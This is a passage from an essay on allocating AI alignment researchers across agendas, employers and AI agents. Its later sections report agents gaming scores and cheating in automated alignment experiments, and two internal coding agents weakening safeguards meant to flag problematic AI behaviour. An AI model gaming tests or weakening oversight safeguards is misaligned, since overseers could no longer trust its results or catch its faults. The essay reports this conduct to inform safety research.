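Money also mattered much less than familiarity. *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, reports that scientists whose past work was in the top 1 percent for similarity to a funding call were far more likely to apply, an effect roughly 100 times larger than for those at the 80th percentile. A funder who announces money for agent foundations should therefore expect applications from mathematicians and decision theorists, and few from people who run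 experiments on language models.

Targeted funding could still be worth the extra cost. Myers found that more productive scientists pursued these grants, which may have more than offset that cost. But the PhD applicants who changed subject had weaker records than those who didn't, so people who move may be stronger or weaker than those who stay. A funder who wants to know how moving affects researchers' work should therefore compare each person's work before and after the move, rather than comparing movers with everyone else.

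### How physicists moved

When the Large Hadron Collider started up in 2010, particle physicists hoped it would find particles beyond those their theory predicted. It didn't, and many turned to other questions, such as dark matter. *Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape* (Gautheron, 2023) compares the abstracts that 2,094 particle physicists wrote from 2000 to 2009 with those they wrote from 2015 to 2019.

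Gautheron inferred from these moves how hard it was to go from each research area to each other one. He then compared that difficulty with a simple measure of the knowledge gap, the share of people in the first area who had no particular expertise in the second. Physicists mostly moved where they could reuse what they knew, and the gap accounted for 58 percent of the variation in difficulty.

Physicists with varied collaborators changed more, while older physicists and those with large networks changed less. Collaborators in the new area mattered most for long moves. Together, these factors explained only 17 percent of the differences between individuals. The study left out anyone who had stopped publishing in the field, so it describes people who adapted successfully and can't show how many failed.

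This method would be easy to copy in alignment. If 30 of 100 interpretability authors have also published on control, but only 2 on agent foundations, control is probably the shorter move for an interpretability researcher. A planner can also replace one long move with two short ones. Suppose agenda C needs another person, and retraining takes 12 months from A to C, 3 months from A to B and 4 months from B to C. Moving someone from B to C and replacing them with someone from A takes 7 months of retraining instead of 12, though it disrupts two people.

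Researchers who retrain also need enough time to make up for the lost work before the results are needed. If someone would be *r* times as useful on the new agenda and produces nothing during *t* months of retraining, the move increases their total contribution only if more than *rt*/(*r* − 1) months remain. For someone who would be 1.5 times as useful, that means more than three years for a 12-month retraining and more than nine months for a 3-month one. People who expect powerful AI soon should therefore prefer moves that need little retraining, unless the researcher would be much more useful on the new agenda. Someone who would be three times as useful could make up for a 12-month retraining within a year and a half of starting it.

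### Three kinds of alignment researcher

Researchers also play different roles on a team. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and sorted researchers into three types. Connectors start new agendas. Iterators quickly run experiments on existing agendas. Amplifiers manage projects, help teams grow and turn research into action.

Technical employers mostly wanted Iterators, but MATS Research thinks the field might gain more from people who can set agendas. Employers' demand could differ from the field's needs because an organisation typically has one Connector as its founder, and everyone else works on the founder's idea. An agenda without an organisation has no employer to advertise jobs on it, so vacancies mainly reflect the needs of existing agendas.

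A researcher's type also suggests how easily they can move. Iterators can probably switch between experimental agendas fairly easily if someone tells them which experiments are worth running. Amplifiers may find it easier still, because running a project well depends less on its subject. Connectors are the hardest to assign because they are often attached to their own ideas. But if a funder moves five Iterators to a new agenda without a Connector, it may get five competent projects whose results don't build on each other.

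Employers had the most trouble finding or teaching research taste, the ability to pick promising questions and set priorities without constant guidance. They also lacked people who could work in large production codebases and, for policy jobs, people with direct government experience. Some said a three-month fellowship was too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. Others suggested four-week work trials, which could screen four to five times as many people. A four-week trial would also let experienced researchers find out whether a new agenda suits them before they give up their old one.

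These are impressions from interviews, and MATS has a stake in them because it trains researchers. It has not formally checked how well its 2024 report on the same subject predicted demand.

### Where fellows go, and which moves are short

Preliminary results from the alumni dataset mentioned earlier suggest that about 80 percent of former fellows still work in AI safety, most of them at non-profits. The true share is probably lower, because the dataset covers only people who list their fellowship on LinkedIn, and those who have left the field have less reason to list it. About 11 percent had gone on to another fellowship, which could be an easy way to change agendas because it comes with a mentor.

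Companies keep many of the people they train. Anthropic has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025, and over 35 percent of those from past cohorts later joined the company full time. Its mentors propose projects and fellows choose among them. Fellows don't need a PhD or experience in machine learning, and successful ones have come from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity. So able beginners with good supervision can move into experimental alignment work from distant fields.

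None of these figures shows how often people move between agendas. The methods themselves give some idea of which moves would be short:

| Move | What carries over | What the person has to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability to AI control | Probes that read a model's activity can also work as monitors | How to test a safeguard against a model that tries to evade it |
| Evaluations to AI control | Test environments for AI agents | How to get useful work from a model nobody trusts |
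| Building misaligned test models to auditing models | Experience of how training creates flaws | How to find a flaw that someone else planted |
| Interpretability to agent foundations | General mathematics and knowledge of real models | How to make progress with definitions and proofs |
| Any technical agenda to government | Technical judgement | How agencies and legislatures make decisions |

The first three moves would probably take weeks or months, and the last two could take years. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a short move like this when it switched from working on sparse autoencoders to working on deceptive test models.

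### Inside the companies or outside

Changing employer can matter as much as changing agenda. AI company staff work with models months ahead of the public ones, as Chandar and Frazier (2026) note in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*. Some safety work is possible only inside these companies. The people MATS Research interviewed said, for example, that nobody outside could study how to reduce harmful outputs in a company's product without making it worse at coding or following instructions. Staff can also argue for a safeguard before the company releases a model.

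Computing power is a weaker reason to join a company, at least for small projects. Anthropic gives each fellow about $15,000 worth of computing a month, or $180,000 a year, which a philanthropic funder could match. Training a large model from scratch would be harder to fund.

On October 8, 2026, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio asked safety-minded researchers to leave the leading companies in an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Bengio admits to having played down colleagues' warnings for a long time and believed whatever allowed the work to continue. Company researchers may be making the same mistake when they conclude that they do the most good where they are. This possibility gives them a reason to ask someone without a stake in the answer, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

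Others had already left. Joe Benton quit Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR, the independent evaluator. He argued in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic the following month. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that important staff who stayed at the company publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe, so people who agree about the danger can evidently disagree about where to work on it.

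Those who stay can reply that if every cautious person left, the companies would build the same systems with fewer people inside to object. The strength of that reply depends on who would replace them. Suppose a senior researcher does 10 units of useful safety work a year at a company, and would do 6 at a non-profit that can't otherwise fill the post.

| If the researcher leaves | Total if they stay | Total if they leave |
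|---|---|---|
| The company hires someone new to safety who does 8 | 10 | 14 |
| The company leaves the post empty | 10 | 6 |
| The company hires someone who does 8, from a safety group where they did 5 | 15 | 14 |

The case for leaving is strongest where the company can find a good replacement and the outside employer can't find anyone. Outside employers often seem to be in that position. METR had money for posts it could not fill, and government bodies need senior people who understand both the technology and the institution. Junior researchers can't readily fill those posts. But experienced safety researchers are scarce everywhere, so the company may well hire its replacement from another safety group, which would cancel the gain.

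This table leaves out the benefits of independence. An outside researcher can publish a result that a company doesn't like without risking a job there, and can pursue an agenda that no company wants if a funder will pay for it. Chandar and Frazier worry that society will lose the expertise to govern AI as professors and students leave universities for the companies. But outsiders often need a company's permission to examine its models, as Redwood Research did in the Hugging Face investigation.

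The better place to work depends on the agenda. Agent foundations research doesn't require access to private models, and much interpretability research can be done on models that anyone can download. But monitoring the agents that a company uses internally requires access that only the company can give. A researcher who moves from theory to monitoring may therefore have to join a company or find an evaluator with access, while one who moves from monitoring to theory loses little by leaving the company.

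### Close an agenda without losing its people

A gap in funding can break up a team before anyone has decided where its members should go. Tham (2020) found that laboratories whose NIH grants were delayed at renewal cut spending by more than 20 percent in an average month over the two years around the delay, and by over 90 percent at the lowest point. Most of the cut came from payments to staff, though other grants made the cut smaller. Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) found that in laboratories with only one main NIH grant, a gap of more than 30 days made staff about 3 percentage points more likely to have no job in the United States, a rise of about 40 percent. These teams were expected to continue their work, so a team whose agenda has ended may lose even more people.

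A funder can reduce that loss by closing an agenda in this order:

1. Tell the team privately and begin the six months of pay promised in the original grant. For four people, that costs two person-years if they do nothing else in the meantime. If training a replacement for someone who leaves the field takes two years, the promise pays for itself by keeping one person who would otherwise have gone. It costs less if they spend part of the time on useful work.

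2. Write the record in the first month, while everyone is still there. Besides the results and code, it should say who knows how to do what. The team's leader should also write a detailed assessment of each person's judgement, speed and independence, because employers on another agenda may not know their work.

3. Ask each person which two or three agendas they would like to join, and compare how much they would add to each. Look at the short moves first. People who work well together should have the chance to move as a group.

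4. Pair each person with a mentor in the new agenda for a four-week trial on a real project. If it goes well, pay for retraining and for some of the mentor's time. If it doesn't, there are still several months left to try something else.

5. Keep a small group on the old agenda only if restarting it would be costly. Suppose keeping two people for three years takes six person-years, and there is a 20 percent chance that someone will want to revive the agenda in that time. If having them there would save ten person-years of relearning, the expected saving is only two, and a good record is the better choice. But if the two would still do three-quarters as much good as they could elsewhere, keeping them really costs only 1.5 person-years, and they should stay. A long delay in restarting would strengthen the case, as it would have for the plutonium bomb if Los Alamos had not kept its small backup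 team.

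## Divide the work between researchers and AI systems

Someone who spends a year retraining may find that AI agents, systems that carry out long computer tasks on their own, already do much of the new job. How much time agents save depends largely on how hard their results are to check. Suppose a researcher takes eight days to produce a result and two to check it. If agents produce the results instead, the researcher can finish five times as many. A new argument about what it means for an AI to have goals might take two days to produce and eight to check, in which case the same agents would raise output by only a quarter.

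When a computer can also check the work, human hours are no longer the main limit. The team is instead short of computing power, good questions and the judgement to tell which results matter. AI systems may even take over the choice of experiments. An agent can write far more candidate programs than anyone can run, since a single run can take anything from hours to decades of chip time, so *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) introduces a model used only to choose which candidates to run.

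### How much research agents can do

OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), measures how agents perform on tasks that the company's own researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without human help 46 percent of the time in October, up from 23 percent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. The success rate was 79 percent for watching training runs for problems and 25 percent for writing code to run finished models. That code is fairly easy to test, so ease of checking can't fully explain the difference. OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise is not a clean measure of improvement in the agents.

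The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at list prices, and the heaviest tenth of users each used at least $23,000. At the median rate, agents would cost $600,000 per researcher over 250 working days. If a safety group outside the companies paid that on top of $500,000 for each researcher, $1 billion would support about 900 researchers for a year instead of 2,000.

People still provide most of the direction. In an earlier report from September, OpenAI found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and that high-level planning made up very little of what agents wrote. Agents may write so little of it because they plan badly or because researchers prefer to plan for themselves.

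METR instead uses set tasks and reports a model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human time, that the model completes about half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated these measurements in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026) reanalyzed METR's earlier data. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would put a horizon of 40 hours anywhere from 17 to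 92.

OpenAI's agents, by contrast, fail slightly more than half the time on real tasks of two to four hours. Their time horizon on real work therefore seems to be a tenth or less of what METR's tests suggest. Real tasks come with vague instructions and unfamiliar code, and nobody has selected them for having a clear answer.

METR also tested models on tasks that need judgement. It asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. There were few such tasks, so they provide little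 evidence of how fast the gap is closing.

Nobody has a good measure of how using AI affects research as a whole. METR ran randomised trials in which software developers worked with and without AI, but its *Progress Report* (2026) says the method is no longer reliable, partly because some developers refused to take part or held back the work that AI would speed up most. In OpenAI's survey, the median researcher would give up 40 percent of the team's headcount to keep the best coding agents. Taken literally, six people with agents are worth ten without, or about 1.7 times as much per person, but the question was hypothetical.

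METR's estimate for Anthropic is a little higher. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises it as AI capabilities there advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution probably explaining most of the increase. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. The estimate is also for capabilities rather than alignment. Epoch AI found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, and warned that it may not extend to other work, which includes much of alignment.

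### Agents that did alignment research

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic, including Jan Leike, gave AI agents the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's answers. Leike's Superalignment team at OpenAI had studied the same problem in 2023. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* scores each method by what fraction of the performance gap it closes between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct answers. If the weak model is right 60 percent of the time and the strong model trained on correct answers is right 80 percent of the time, a method that reaches 70 percent scores 0.5.

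Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer, and their best score was 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The agents had more time, 800 hours in total compared with roughly 110 for the two people, assuming eight-hour days. They could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked.

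The agents' methods worked less well outside the setting where they were developed. The team tried two of them on mathematics and programming. One worked on both, while the other failed on programming. When the team tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. In mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer was usually right. In programming, they worked out which model had written each solution and which models were more often correct.

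In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (August 2026) set AI agents to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small models, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. They could see their scores on three to five standard tests, but a further test was hidden. For all ten behaviours, models trained with the agents' top method scored better on the hidden test than the untrained model. The methods chosen for further trials also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

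For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their ideas covered seven of the behaviours, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. Running five agents for the full 48 hours cost $960 in model fees, at about $4 per agent per hour, before the cost of chips for training. Eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200.

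Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest, because the researchers never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't revise them. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 useless methods were each scored with a random error of 2 points, the luckiest would appear to gain about 5 points. The hidden test largely guards against mistaking such luck for improvement.

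Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 agent runs and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, some built training data to imitate the test, and some hid a step that broke the rules. The true rate could be higher because some cheating may have gone undetected.

Agents can crowd into the same ideas, as people do. In the April experiment, nine agents free to choose their own directions soon converged on a few methods. Another nine, which each started from a different direction, improved faster and finished higher. But the directions don't have to come from experts. In August, 30 runs that began with a researcher's idea did no better than 30 in which the agents chose for themselves.

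Both experiments used problems that a computer can score, and Chen and colleagues contrast these with scalable oversight and with getting a model to reveal what it knows. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations. METR found AI least useful for designing evaluations. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), which examined how agents create benchmarks, or standard tests, similarly found that people were still pivotal for ideas. It also found that agents were not good enough at locating hacks, the shortcuts that earn a score without doing the task.

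For now, it makes more sense to divide the tasks within an agenda than to hand whole agendas to machines:

| Agenda | Work to give agents first | Work for people to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Removing known bad behaviour | Proposing, running and comparing methods | Choosing the tests and hiding some of them |
| Evaluations | Building and running test environments | Deciding what to measure and what would count as danger |
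| Interpretability | Training probes and comparing them with simpler tools | Deciding whether an explanation is right and whether it matters |
| Agent foundations | Proving stated theorems and looking for counterexamples | Choosing the definitions |

### If AI triples output on one agenda

Suppose 100 people are split between two agendas. One produces results that a computer can check, such as training out bad behaviour, and the other is conceptual. Each has a 40 percent chance of being the right approach, and at most one is right. As in the earlier worked split, returns fall as an agenda grows, so the best split without AI is 50/50. Now suppose AI triples each person's output on the checkable agenda but doesn't affect output on the conceptual one.

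| People an agenda needs, without AI, for 63 percent of its potential | Best split with AI (checkable/conceptual) | Chance of success if nobody moves | Chance with the best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80/20 | 30.0% | 31.8% |
| 50 | 39/61 | 63.3% | 64.3% |

If an agenda needs 200 people, the checkable agenda is still far from finished even with AI. AI helps each person there achieve more, so others should join them. If an agenda needs only 50 people, the checkable agenda's existing staff reach 95 percent of its potential with AI. Little work remains, so some of them should move to the conceptual agenda.

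If *a* people work on an agenda that needs *K* people to reach 63 percent of its potential, using AI to triple everyone's output multiplies the next person's contribution by 3 × exp(−2*a*/*K*). The next person therefore adds more than before only while *a* is below about 0.55*K*. At that turning point, the existing staff would reach about 81 percent of the potential with AI's help. A research lead who can't estimate *K* can still ask whether the agenda would be nearly finished if its present team worked three times as fast.

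If a safe system needs both agendas, people should move towards the conceptual one in either case, because it now delays the whole system. The best splits become about 45/55 and 36/64. A shortage of computing power has a similar effect. If 20 people and their agents already keep all the available chips busy, another person adds little to the checkable agenda, however productive its staff have become.

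AI raises the chance of success by more than 12 percentage points in both rows, while moving researchers between agendas adds one or two. Retraining would easily cancel a gain that small, so an existing team usually has no reason to switch quickly. New researchers can join whichever agenda now needs them more.

### Where people should work before automation arrives

Some people want researchers to concentrate now on making automated alignment research trustworthy. Anthropic argues that safety research will have to be automated to keep pace as AI begins to build itself. If so, its value will depend on whether people can tell good results from bad. Suppose agents propose 100 methods, of which 20 are sound, and a test passes 90 percent of the sound methods and 30 percent of the unsound ones. Only 43 percent of the methods that pass are sound. Tripling the number of proposals leaves that share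 unchanged, but improving the test so that it passes only 10 percent of unsound methods raises the share to 69 percent.

The danger is greatest where people check results by judgement, since flawed judgement lets an automated researcher's errors through, as Bowkis and colleagues argue in a paper that Chen and colleagues cite. EconoTimes also reports that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. Researchers could test how well experienced reviewers catch errors by planting some in agents' alignment research. If the reviewers miss many, and miss more as the agents improve, more people should work on checking. If simple checks catch nearly all the errors, a few specialists may be enough.

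Others argue from comparative advantage that people should work on the conceptual problems that machines handle badly, and METR's results on judgement tasks support this. An experienced theorist who switches to running experiments may be competing with an agent that costs $4 an hour. But machines may not stay bad at conceptual problems. Suppose a problem would take a person four years, and in two years agents will be able to solve it in three months. The theorist's first two years of work are then useful only if unfinished work helps, for example by showing which question the agents should answer. Conceptual researchers should therefore favour problems whose early stages would improve the questions or tests that agents work with, such as defining deception precisely. The case for assigning people to conceptual work would be stronger if models' scores on judgement tasks stalled for a year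 or two while their scores on checkable tasks kept rising.

A more sceptical view is that nobody should plan around automation that may come late or work badly. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google. According to Faisal's report of Naam's figures, agents could handle real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google with an 80 percent success rate. Estimates extrapolated from METR's tests were 33 and 41 times longer. METR (2026) thought Claude Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, though it was a substantial improvement on checkable tasks. Better monitoring of today's models is useful whether or not automation comes soon and works well.

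Naam had little data from Anthropic, which may be ahead. The 80 percent standard is also stricter than some work needs. If an agent succeeds 46 percent of the time and its attempts are independent, three attempts give an 84 percent chance of at least one success. That is enough when a computer can identify the attempt that worked, but it helps little when a person has to study all three. The sceptics' case would be stronger if agents' success on real tasks levelled off, or if the methods agents found kept failing outside the tests used to find them, as one did in the April experiment.

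The choice between these positions depends partly on how likely automation is to arrive in time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher's work on checking automated research is worth 30 units if automation arrives in time and 2 if it doesn't, while ordinary monitoring research is worth 10 either way. Checking is then the better choice if the chance of automation arriving in time is above about 29 percent. Monitoring is better for someone who puts the chance at 20 percent, although the first few people to work on checking might add far more than 30 units, which could make checking the better choice for them even at 20 percent.

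Research leads can collect better evidence from their own teams than these forecasts provide. They can record how many human hours go into each result that passes an independent check, including hours spent on agents' failed attempts. If the hours per result fall by two-thirds on one agenda and stay level on another, results per human hour have tripled on the first, as in the worked case. The leads can then ask how much work remains on that agenda.
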